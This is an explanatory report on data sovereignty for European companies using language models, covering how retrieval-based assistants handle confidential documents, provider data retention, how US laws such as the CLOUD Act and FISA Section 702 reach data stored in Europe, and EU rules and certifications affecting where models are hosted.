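# Data sovereignty and the demand for European and self-hosted AI models

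## What data sovereignty means for a company using a language model

Data sovereignty is control over data and the systems that process them, including which states can legally force someone to hand over the data or switch off the systems. It is broader than data residency, which is only the physical location where data are stored and processed. The issue arises for European companies when they want to use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on confidential documents. The model would usually run on computers owned by another company, most often an American one. US firms control over 90% of the EU cloud market, according to *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

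The Joint Research Centre defines EU digital sovereignty as the EU's capacity to exercise "strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying open and connected to the rest of the world. This definition is loose and meant for a union of states, and the Centre's researchers concede that the term still lacks a clear, shared meaning. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to reduce dependence on non-EU suppliers, but the journalist Szczepanski (2026) reports in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* that the proposal never defines the term. The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) comes closer to a definition a company can use, because it lists private organisations, alongside states and the EU, among those who should have "final decision-making authority" over their own activities.

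A company's concern is still narrower than a state's. The French and German governments worry about whole economies depending on the same foreign technology. They want to know how much of a digital service's value arises inside the EU, and they suggest looking at where a supplier's employees and research are. A manufacturer has little reason to care where its supplier's engineers live. It cares whether its drawings stay secret, whether the service works reliably and what it all costs. American software on the manufacturer's own servers might meet all these needs, and a government could still call that a dependence. France and Germany set no conditions for private purchasing, but offer their criteria as a toolbox for firms that want to assess their own dependencies.

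### An example company and some vocabulary

A hypothetical German machine builder with 5,000 employees has decades of drawings, calculations, test reports and change notices on its file servers, and its engineers struggle to find anything in them. The company wants an assistant that can search these documents and answer questions in ordinary German, with references. Much smaller firms want similar tools. *Wissensbewahrung in KMU* (Schmauder, Ott and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for preserving know-how in small and medium-sized companies that combines locally run language models with traditional search algorithms.

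A language model takes in text and repeatedly computes a likely next word until it reaches a stopping point. What it learned in training is stored in a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Running the trained model on an input is called inference. A model provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others. Most providers of frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, keep the weights to themselves. Customers use these models through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Other providers publish their weights, so anyone who accepts the licence can download and run the model. These are called open-weight models. "Open source" is a stricter term. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), an expert report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), applies it only to models whose licence lets anyone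 use, study, modify and distribute them for any purpose. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own documents, which changes its weights.

A cloud service is computing power or software that a customer rents on demand over a network. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), distinguishes three kinds, and the machine builder could use a language model through any of them. It could rent bare virtual machines and install a model itself, rent a platform with tools for building its own assistant, or subscribe to a finished application. The largest sellers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Self-hosting means that the company runs the model itself, on hardware it owns or on rented hardware whose software and access it controls. A large model needs powerful servers, though a small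 one will run on an ordinary computer.

### One request, from the screen to deletion

An engineer might ask the assistant why the company changed the seal on a spindle housing in 2019. Before the assistant can use the company's documents to answer, the company has to prepare them. The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, describes the usual procedure for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. Software cuts each document into short passages called chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The vectors are stored in a vector database, often together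 with the chunks themselves. If the chunks are included, the database contains a second copy of the archive's text, so its host also holds the company's designs.

The engineer types the question. At this point the assistant holds the question, the engineer's account name and the time. The embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and a search program, the retriever, looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest. Say it finds a change notice, a paragraph about a failed pressure test and part of a material specification. The software adds these to the question and sends the resulting text, called the extended prompt, to the language model. The extended prompt contains a page of confidential engineering information, even though the question was innocuous. The company's access rules have to take effect before the software adds the chunks, because a language model cannot control which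 user may see which information. The DSK therefore puts the restrictions on the database and the source documents.

If the model runs at a provider, the extended prompt leaves the company here. It travels encrypted, but someone has to decrypt it before an ordinary model service can process it. For requests to OpenAI's European address, its subcontractor Cloudflare does this within the region. The model then computes its answer but stores neither the prompt nor the answer. Microsoft, which sells models from OpenAI and others through its Azure cloud, describes them as stateless in this sense. However, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results of the calculation for up to 24 hours on the machines that ran the model, to avoid repeating work on similar prompts. Neither company trains its models on this material unless the customer agrees.

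What the provider stores after that depends on which feature the assistant's software calls, so the machine builder's programmers may be setting the company's retention policy without noticing. OpenAI's Responses interface keeps the exchange for at least 30 days by default, while its Conversations interface keeps it until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, as well as the contents of its ready-made vector database, where a customer might have put the entire archive to save time.

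Providers also create records when they monitor for misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automatic classifiers. Microsoft uses algorithms to look for signs of abuse. If they find any, the company may take a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, first by AI models and then by employees if necessary. Customers can apply for exemptions. OpenAI's strictest setting, Zero Data Retention, keeps customer content out of the logs, but OpenAI must first approve the customer, and some features still store data. OpenAI may also withdraw the setting from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice.

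The assistant probably saves the engineer's chat. A year later, a contract obliges the machine builder to destroy the pressure test report. It then has to delete the original, its chunks and vectors, any saved chats that quote it, and whatever the provider stored. Deleting the chunks and vectors is easy in the company's own vector database, since each entry has an address and an administrator can delete it. OpenAI removes data from its vector database servers 30 days after the customer deletes them, and keeps them indefinitely if the customer doesn't.

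Deleting the report would have been much harder if the company had fine-tuned a model on its test reports. The weights could then contain traces of the report, and the DSK sees no general solution yet for deleting information from a language model. The company could still delete the whole fine-tuned model, which Microsoft allows, and train another without the report.

### Four questions in one word

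A buyer who asks whether such a service is sovereign usually wants to know where the data are, whose law binds the operator, who can read the data, and who can stop the service.

Location is the easiest part of data sovereignty to buy. OpenAI will store an approved customer's content in Europe and run inference there, with a 10% surcharge on its newer models. The offer excludes what OpenAI calls system data, such as account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests, which may go elsewhere. In seven other regions, including the United Kingdom and Japan, OpenAI offers local storage but not local inference. Microsoft also treats storage and processing separately. Its "Global" option keeps stored data in the geography the customer chose but may send prompts to wherever the model runs, while its "DataZone" option keeps the processing of an EU customer's prompts inside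 the EU.

Suppose the machine builder pays to keep every design document in the EU. The operator is still a US company, and US authorities can in some circumstances order it to produce data it holds abroad. Some buyers therefore practise jurisdictional hosting, which means choosing a host by the law that binds its operator and owners as well as by the location of its servers. Ownership matters as much as which company signs the contract, because the German subsidiary of a US company is still US-controlled.

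Who can read the data depends partly on staff and technology. Microsoft's human reviewers can open only material that its monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. Each request needs a manager's approval, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too. These rules restrict who can read the data fairly well, but they don't change Microsoft's legal obligations. Conversely, a German host with German owners may have administrators who can open the logs, or it may pass prompts on to outside suppliers, a risk that the EDPB report lists separately.

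The provider is the first party that can stop the service, and a company that shields its data from the provider's staff can increase the risk of losing access. If a machine builder obtains an exemption from human review at Microsoft, the company's reviewers do not see its drawings. Automated checks may continue, however, and if they point to severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of a later suspension. A model can also become unavailable to more than one customer. In June 2026, nine days after the Commission presented its proposals, a leading US model abruptly went out of service. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* treats this as a demonstration of Europe's dependence.

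Suppose the machine builder downloads an open-weight model and runs it in its own server room. The data are in the building, a German company operates the model, and no model provider can switch it off remotely. But if nobody has set up access rights on the vector database, all 5,000 employees can read the designs through the assistant, including any who later leave for a competitor.

Public bodies that have tried to measure sovereignty divide it along similar lines. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published criteria for cloud customers in April 2026. According to arc42's summary, *C3A*, the criteria separately cover control of the provider, data location, access management, operating staff and continued operation once outside support stops. They are not binding, and customers choose the ones that fit their own risks. The BSI covers technical security separately in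 an older catalogue, according to heise's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*. The European Commission (2026) scores its own cloud suppliers on 48 criteria in eight categories, and separates legal and jurisdictional questions from those about data and AI.

### Where the model can run

The machine builder has roughly six ways to get its assistant:

- It can call a US model provider's own service over the internet, with or without European data residency.
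- It can use a model through a hyperscaler's European data centres, under the hyperscaler's contract.
- It can buy a sovereign cloud, a service whose seller promises to limit foreign access or control, with protections that vary from one seller to the next.
- It can go to a European-owned company that runs models on European servers.
- It can rent hardware and run an open-weight model there, keeping the software and the access rights in its own hands.
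- It can run an open-weight model on machines it owns.

On rented machines, the company may be able to add confidential computing, which processes data in a hardware-protected area meant to keep the machine's operator from reading them. It can also mix arrangements, for instance by keeping the vector database on its own premises and sending only the extended prompts to a provider. The DSK points out that with retrieval, the model needs to know less by itself because the facts come from the company's own documents, so a smaller model that runs on the company's premises may be enough.

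## How US law can reach data stored in Europe

Two US laws matter most to a European company that sends documents to a US-controlled provider. The CLOUD Act of 2018 covers demands that criminal investigators make to a provider in a particular case. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a judge's approval for each person. Neither law exempts data stored in Europe. European law limits what a provider may hand over, so a provider can face conflicting legal duties.

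### A criminal investigator's demand

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. US investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013, but Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the law of the time did not reach data stored abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires providers of communication, storage and processing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

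Suppose our German machine builder uses an assistant run by a US model provider. The FBI suspects that one of the machine builder's customers has passed machines it bought on to a foreign weapons programme. A prosecutor asks a US judge for a warrant, which the judge can issue only on probable cause to believe that the machine builder's account contains evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe what the investigators may take. They serve it on the provider in the United States, whose staff retrieve the data, wherever it is stored, and hand it over. Nobody enters the German data centre or asks a German court for permission. The judge can also forbid the provider to tell the machine builder, usually for a limited time. State prosecutors can use the same procedure.

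Investigators can get records about an account more easily than the account's contents. They can often obtain a customer's name, login times or payment details with a subpoena, which requires no finding of probable cause. OpenAI calls roughly this material "system data" and excludes it from its European residency offer.

Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, told a French National Assembly committee under oath in May 2026 that any demand for content requires a judge and probable cause to expect evidence of a serious, specific crime, such as terrorism or child abuse (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She was right about the judge and probable cause, but her description of the law is too narrow, because a US warrant can also concern tax fraud or a breach of export rules. The CLOUD Act's limit to serious crime applies to foreign governments that use its agreements to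 approach US providers directly.

Because the test is control, a server's location doesn't decide whether a US company must hand over the data on it. American courts already used this test to decide which documents a party to a lawsuit must produce. Some courts ask whether the party has a legal right to obtain the documents, and others ask whether it can obtain them in practice. A US parent company can normally instruct its wholly owned German subsidiary, and its engineers may be able to log in to the subsidiary's machines. A contract that keeps the data in Germany changes neither fact. The US company might not have control if it only supplies software to an independent host. De Bilbao said that Microsoft has this arrangement with Bleu, a French cloud company created by Orange and Capgemini, in which Microsoft has no shares and no operational control.

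A provider can only produce data it has. A warrant could reach the machine builder's whole archive if the company has uploaded it to the provider's vector database. If the company keeps the archive on its own servers and the provider stores no prompts, a warrant for stored data would yield little beyond account records. Encryption helps when only the customer has the key, but an ordinary model service has to decrypt a prompt to answer it.

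The provider can object in two ways. The first is a motion created by the CLOUD Act, which the provider has to file within 14 days. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government", meaning one with a CLOUD Act agreement in force. By 2025 the United Kingdom and Australia had such an agreement, but the EU and Germany did not. For German data the provider therefore has to rely on the second way, an older doctrine called comity, under which a US judge weighs the interests of both countries and may still enforce the warrant. The judge considers how important and specific the request is, whether investigators could get the evidence another way, and how severely the foreign law would punish the provider.

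### Collection under Section 702

The US government can use Section 702 without suspecting anyone of a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification with rules for choosing targets, handling what the agencies collect and searching it later. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews these rules and can approve them for up to a year. The government then sends providers directives that oblige them to help. Analysts choose the individual targets, who must be non-US persons reasonably believed to be outside the US, and the purpose must be to obtain foreign intelligence.

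A provider can challenge a directive in the same court. The government can ask the court to enforce the directive, and the court can punish a provider that still refuses. The customer does not take part in the proceedings and will probably never hear of the directive.

US intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the privacy community anoni.net. *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, which the House Intelligence Committee Democrats wrote in support of the law, describes the targets as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. A machine builder is none of these, but a weapons proliferator might write to its sales department because precision machine tools can make missile parts. The legal definition of foreign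 intelligence is also broader than the list, since it includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to US national defence or foreign affairs.

The range of companies that must help has grown too. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme who works at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified to Congress that a 2024 law let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of US companies and organisations. This matters more for smaller firms with access to communications equipment than for large cloud companies, which the older definition already covered.

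Executive Order 14086, issued in October 2022, bars US intelligence agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give US companies a commercial advantage. The agencies may still collect commercial information to protect national security, and a later president can revoke the order.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The law lets existing authorisations run to the end of their term, and the court reportedly approved the latest one in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service explains that directives issued under that authorisation still bind providers, who keep their protection from lawsuits by customers. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection under these orders.

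Congress had not restored the law by early December. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Democratic majority arrives in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) criticises this plan because that majority would probably reform the programme. However, the main reform under discussion would not help a German company. It would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, but, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out, they could still search foreigners' data without one.

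Foreigners would benefit more if Section 702 expired. US agencies would then generally need a separate court order for each target of this kind of surveillance, and would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Few manufacturers would meet that description. But two senior Republican senators have already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. US agencies also collect communications outside the United States under presidential authority, which doesn't depend on Section 702.

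### What European law forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The name of the engineer who signed a drawing of a spindle housing is personal data, and so is the account name attached to each question, but the drawing itself is not. Chapter V of the GDPR allows companies to send personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately, the parties have agreed to safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, or a narrow exception applies.

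Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign court or authority is recognised or enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country's authorities ask another's for evidence. The article still allows transfers on the other grounds in Chapter V. According to guidelines the EDPB finalised in 2025, a provider that receives a foreign demand needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a Chapter V ground for sending them abroad. A US warrant alone provides neither. A company can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for unlawful transfers.

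The spindle drawing falls under Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and covers non-personal data held in the EU. Cloud providers have to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from gaining access where this would conflict with EU or national law, including the protection of trade secrets. A foreign order based on an international agreement is enforceable. Without an agreement, the provider may comply only if three conditions hold:

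- The foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for instance by naming suspects or offences.
- A competent foreign court can review the provider's objection.
- That court can take into account the interests that EU law protects.

Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum, and it must tell the customer first unless secrecy is necessary for a law enforcement investigation. A well-drafted US warrant could plausibly meet these conditions, so the Data Act restricts foreign access to company secrets without banning it. A Section 702 directive would be harder to reconcile with them, because no judge reviews the individual target.

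These European rules give a provider grounds to contest a US warrant, but they cannot stop an American judge from enforcing it. A US court weighing comity (deference to foreign law) will consider whether disclosure would break that law and what the penalty would be. A provider with no duty under European law to refuse disclosure would have a weaker case.

In January 2023, Germany's data protection authorities decided that the possibility of a US parent ordering its European subsidiary to send data is not in itself a transfer under the GDPR. But a customer that uses a US-controlled host in Germany, as the machine builder does, has to consider that possibility when judging whether the host is reliable enough to process personal data.

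### The agreement that keeps failing

Many European companies send personal data to the United States under legal arrangements that the EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down, first Safe Harbor in 2015 and then Privacy Shield in 2020, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts. Both cases began with complaints about Facebook by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. In the second, known as Schrems II, the court found that Section 702 and related programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to take a complaint to an independent court. It upheld standard contractual clauses, but a company that relies on them has to check whether the destination country's law lets the recipient comply with them. If it doesn't, the company has to add protection or stop sending data.

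The United States responded with Executive Order 14086, which requires intelligence collection to be necessary and proportionate. It also created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. On that basis, the Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023. US organisations that join by certifying that they follow its rules can receive personal data from Europe without another transfer mechanism, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Court Upholds the Validity of the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains. More than 3,700 had joined by November 2026.

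Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October. Latombe also chaired the committee that questioned Microsoft in May 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds of appeal:

- The General Court found the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges good enough. Latombe says they are not.
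- It held that what matters is whether the text creating the Review Court contains sufficient safeguards, whatever kind of text it is. Latombe replies that European law requires a tribunal "previously established by law", while the executive branch set this one up.
- It accepted that US agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval, provided that judges can review the collection afterwards. Latombe argues that the court misread Schrems II and later judgments.
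- It saw no fatal problem in the president's power to update the permitted purposes of bulk collection in secret. Latombe calls the court's reasoning contradictory.

The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026. On 29 June that year, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. The ruling weakened part of the basis for the European Commission's approval of the framework, which had relied on the agency's independence. In July the EDPB's chair asked the European Commission to examine the consequences (Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). In *US Supreme Court just blew EU-US data transfers*, Schrems's organisation, noyb, called for the European Commission to withdraw its approval.

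EU and US officials have defended the framework. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes the Commission's Louisa Klingvall as saying that the ruling mainly concerns commercial enforcement "rather than the government access side" and does not affect the other transfer tools. This only partly addresses the concern, because if a president can dismiss officials whom Congress tried to protect, it is harder to rely on protections for the Review Court's judges that the executive branch wrote itself. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge in August.

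If the framework fell, US agencies would keep the powers they have now. European companies would lose a simple legal basis for sending personal data and would have to rely on contractual clauses and case-by-case checks. The framework's survival therefore does little to protect the machine builder's drawings, which mostly contain no personal data.

### What Microsoft and the Cologne lawyers said

Before 2025, the conflict between these laws mainly concerned specialists. On 10 June that year, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). A senator asked Carniaux to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux said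 he could not guarantee this, but added that it had never happened (PPC Land, *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*). The managers also said that Microsoft resists unfounded requests but hands over the data if it is compelled to (ActuIA, *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*).

Many people who want European alternatives quote this testimony, and they sometimes read too much into it. Carniaux confirmed what the CLOUD Act had plainly required for seven years. He did not reveal that any data had actually been disclosed, and an honest Amazon or Google manager would have had to give the same answer. Still, the testimony showed buyers that a provider promising to use European data centres is not promising to disobey a US court.

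A March 2025 legal opinion by the University of Cologne for Germany's Interior Ministry similarly concluded that US authorities can compel providers to produce data stored in Europe, because the obligation depends on who controls the data rather than where it is stored. The opinion found that a US parent company can be made to produce data held by its German subsidiary. It also warned that US law can reach European companies with relevant business in the United States. The opinion became public in December 2025 after a freedom of information request.

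If a provider encrypts its customers' data so that it cannot read them, it cannot hand them over in readable form either. But US procedural rules can oblige a company to preserve evidence it expects a court to demand, and the lawyers warned that a provider might be penalized for deliberately making itself unable to comply. The CLOUD Act itself creates no duty to decrypt.

### How large is the risk?

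Published counts of such disclosures are very low. Amazon's cloud division said in 2025 that it had not disclosed any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began reporting this figure in 2020. De Bilbao told the National Assembly under oath in 2026 that Microsoft had never given a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority. That statement does not cover private companies or customers in Germany.

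Such counts are also incomplete. US law lets companies publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad bands, which may start at zero. Counts of disclosed content omit account records. A gag order may keep a customer from learning about its own case, though the provider can normally include the case in its totals. The US government's figure of 349,823 targets does not show how many of them used a particular cloud or AI service, or how many companies wrote to them. The numbers also describe past practice, and a company choosing a system for ten years has to consider how a future administration might behave.

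Even so, most companies should arguably worry more about ordinary security than about US warrants, which require probable cause. In a 2025 survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, 87% of companies reported theft, espionage or sabotage in the previous year, and Bitkom estimated the total damage at about €289 billion. These figures rely on the companies' own estimates and include offline crime, but no comparable figures exist for US warrants. A machine builder that moves its AI assistant from a well-defended hyperscaler to a neglected server in its basement may reduce a remote legal risk but become more vulnerable to crime, which is a more common threat.

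The argument is weaker for companies with good reason to expect interest from American authorities, such as an arms manufacturer, a supplier to a sanctioned country or a law firm defending a client against US prosecutors. A single disclosure could hurt such a company badly, even if disclosures are rare on average. Good security does not protect against a lawful order, because the provider's own authorised staff carry it out. It would make sense for the machine builder to separate the few documents with military or legal significance from the thousands of old test reports that no government is likely to want.

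### European companies and European states

Choosing a European-owned provider reduces exposure to US law but doesn't always end it. A US branch or enough business in the United States may give US courts jurisdiction over a foreign company, and they can then order it to produce data. A German cloud company that sells to American customers might receive a CLOUD Act warrant. Whether it has to comply depends on its ties to the United States and on who controls the data. A separate US subsidiary with no access to the German servers offers better protection than a single company with one worldwide administration system.

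In a similar case in Canada, police obtained an order for subscriber data connected with servers that the French company OVHcloud runs in France, Britain and Australia. In September 2025 an Ontario judge refused to release OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary from the order, although French law punishes disclosure outside official channels. The company contested the decision.

The machine builder can also receive a demand directly. If it has a sales office in Ohio and becomes involved in a US investigation or lawsuit, a court may order it to produce relevant documents under its control, including those in Germany. Running the model on its own hardware would not change this, but the company would at least know what investigators want and could object, whereas a provider might have to keep a demand secret from its customer.

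US investigators can also ask Germany for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. A German authority checks the request and obtains the evidence under German law. This route is slower than serving a warrant on a US provider, but it is the preferred one under Article 48 of the GDPR.

European governments have their own powers over data in Europe. De Bilbao reminded the French deputies of the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026 and lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider in another to produce data, wherever the data are stored. A French judge could use it to order a host in Germany to hand over an account's contents, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. European intelligence services also intercept communications, and French law, for example, has separate rules for monitoring international traffic. A German company that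 moves from a US to a French host will usually have better legal remedies, because EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply, but a foreign state will still have power over its provider.

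## European rules that require or reward local hosting

No general EU law requires a private company to run its language model in Europe or buy it from a European-owned provider. Some records cannot leave the EU without permission, and banks, hospitals and law firms have their own rules. Otherwise, a company that insists on European hosting is usually responding to a customer's contract or to questions from an auditor or insurer. These demands can matter as much as a law, but the company can negotiate them or turn down the business if meeting them is too much trouble.

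The machine builder faces only modest legal limits on where it keeps its data. The GDPR's transfer rules cover the names in its files. German tax law lets it keep electronic accounts anywhere in the EU, and elsewhere with the tax office's permission. Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which controls goods and know-how with possible military uses, sending listed technical data to a server outside the EU can count as an export that needs a licence. The list includes some high-precision machine tools, so the rule may cover a few of the company's drawings. A US company's data centre in Frankfurt can satisfy all these rules, as long as nobody outside the EU can open the controlled drawings.

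### Critical sectors and banks

The machine builder also has duties under NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive. Annex I of the directive lists "sectors of high criticality" such as energy, banking and health, and Annex II lists other critical sectors, including machinery. Large companies in Annex I sectors are usually "essential entities", which authorities supervise more closely. The machine builder is an "important entity" because its sector is in Annex II.

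Both kinds of company must manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from direct suppliers. They must also plan for outages and send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. Before sending its archive to a model provider, the machine builder should therefore ask how well the provider protects the data and what happens if the service fails. NIS2 does not require EU location or EU control.

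Financial companies have stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and similar firms since January 2025. If a bank wants a language model to help assess loan applications, and classes this as a critical or important function, it must consider before signing a contract whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends on that provider for other important services. The contract must name the countries where the provider will process and store data. The bank also needs a documented, tested exit plan. This could mean keeping documents and prompts in a form that other models can use, and regularly running old cases through a second model to check whether its answers are good enough.

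DORA's preamble states that the act imposes no duty to store or process data in the EU, and the act does not require European ownership. Its one local requirement concerns non-EU providers that the supervisors designate as critical. Financial companies may use such a provider only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. DORA's rules on concentration can count against a European host that already runs most of a bank's other systems.

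### Health data and professional secrets

France requires companies that host health data for hospitals, doctors or patients to have an HDS certificate. A certified host must store the data in the European Economic Area and tell customers about any exposure to non-European law. The host doesn't need European owners, and the big US cloud providers are certified. A hospital that hosts its own patients' data does not need the certificate.

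German law allows hospitals, doctors and health insurers in the statutory system to process health data in a cloud in the EU, the wider European Economic Area, Switzerland or a country that the Commission considers adequate under the GDPR. The company that processes the data must have an establishment in Germany and a current report under C5, a German catalogue of security criteria. A US provider that has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework could arguably process the data in the United States, though it would lose that option if the framework ended. The German rule applies regardless of who owns the provider.

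Lawyers, tax advisers and doctors in Germany can go to prison for disclosing their clients' or patients' secrets. Since 2017 they have been able to share secrets with an outside service provider when its work requires it, provided they bind the provider to secrecy. A lawyer who uses a service abroad must normally make sure that secrets have comparable protection there. A careful lawyer might doubt that a US service meets this standard, although the rule doesn't itself require EU location or control. The machine builder isn't under this duty, but its patent attorney is, and both may well want to put the same invention into an AI assistant.

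### SecNumCloud, C5 and the missing EU certificate

SecNumCloud, a qualification from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has shaped the European debate about trustworthy clouds. To qualify, a host must have its head office in the EU and process data there. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the capital or votes, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%. American software is still allowed, and a cloud that runs Google's technology under the control of the French defence company Thales qualified in December 2025. French law requires state bodies to seek this kind of protection when they put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud, but the requirement does not apply to private manufacturers.

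C5, from Germany's BSI, does not require local hosting or European control. An independent auditor examines the provider's security measures and writes a report, which also states where the provider processes data and which country's law applies, so customers can judge their exposure to foreign law. Many private companies ask for C5, although few outside healthcare have to.

The EU has been trying since 2020 to agree on a common certificate, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). Earlier drafts would have required providers at the highest level to be immune from non-EU law, much as SecNumCloud does. A 2024 draft dropped this condition after long disagreement between member states, and the scheme still doesn't exist. The Commission now wants EUCS to cover technical security and a new law to cover foreign control.

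### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

That law is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. According to the proposal, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The act would use public purchasing to help EU providers. It also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and includes measures to speed up construction.

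In early December 2026 the act was still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate, must agree on the same text for it to become law. EPRS notes that both had called for more digital sovereignty before the Commission proposed the act. On 11 November Parliament presented a report aimed at reducing dependence on foreign cloud and AI services, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Such reports normally propose amendments for members to vote on. The rules would apply from a year after the act entered into force, so they are unlikely to affect any purchase before 2028.

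The act would create four assurance levels, which are grades of protection from foreign control. Each level includes the requirements of those below it. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the detailed criteria.

| Level | Who may control the provider | Main requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | A company established in the EU, with its infrastructure and customer data there | The provider itself, with a review by a national authority unless the provider is small or medium-sized |
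| 2 | Anyone, if safeguards prevent foreign access and disruption | Staff and technical support in the EU as well, and a security certificate | An independent auditor, then the national authority |
| 3 | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission has approved | Staff who are EU citizens | As for level 2 |
| 4 | EU owners only | No foreign control over how the software develops, and a higher security certificate | As for level 2 |

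Every two years, each member state would assess which public activities contribute to "the preservation of public order" and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. It would have to consider how sensitive the data are and what harm foreign access or an interruption could do. The Commission would set the method and could overrule the result. All other public bodies would use level 1.

Levels 2 to 4 depend partly on the EUCS certificate, which does not yet exist, though national certificates would be accepted until it does. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, asked for more detail on this uncertainty and a clearer account of the cost of moving between clouds.

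### One hospital, two providers

A German city hospital wants a language model that summarises patients' records for doctors. One bidder is the Irish subsidiary of a US model provider, with servers in Frankfurt. The other is a German-owned company that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre. Wilson Sonsini, in its legal blog WSGR Data Advisor, interprets the proposal as treating remotely hosted AI systems as cloud services, so the hospital would have to choose a service that meets the required level.

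Member states must examine the health sector, but Germany might decide that emergency care contributes to public order and appointment letters do not. If it grouped the record summaries with the appointment letters, both bidders could qualify at level 1. The US-controlled bidder would have to keep metadata and usage statistics in the EU along with the records, unless the hospital explicitly required otherwise. OpenAI's current European residency offer would not be enough. The bidder would also have to guarantee that its home country does not make companies report unexploited software flaws to the authorities, as China does. The level 1 requirements would not protect the records from a US warrant.

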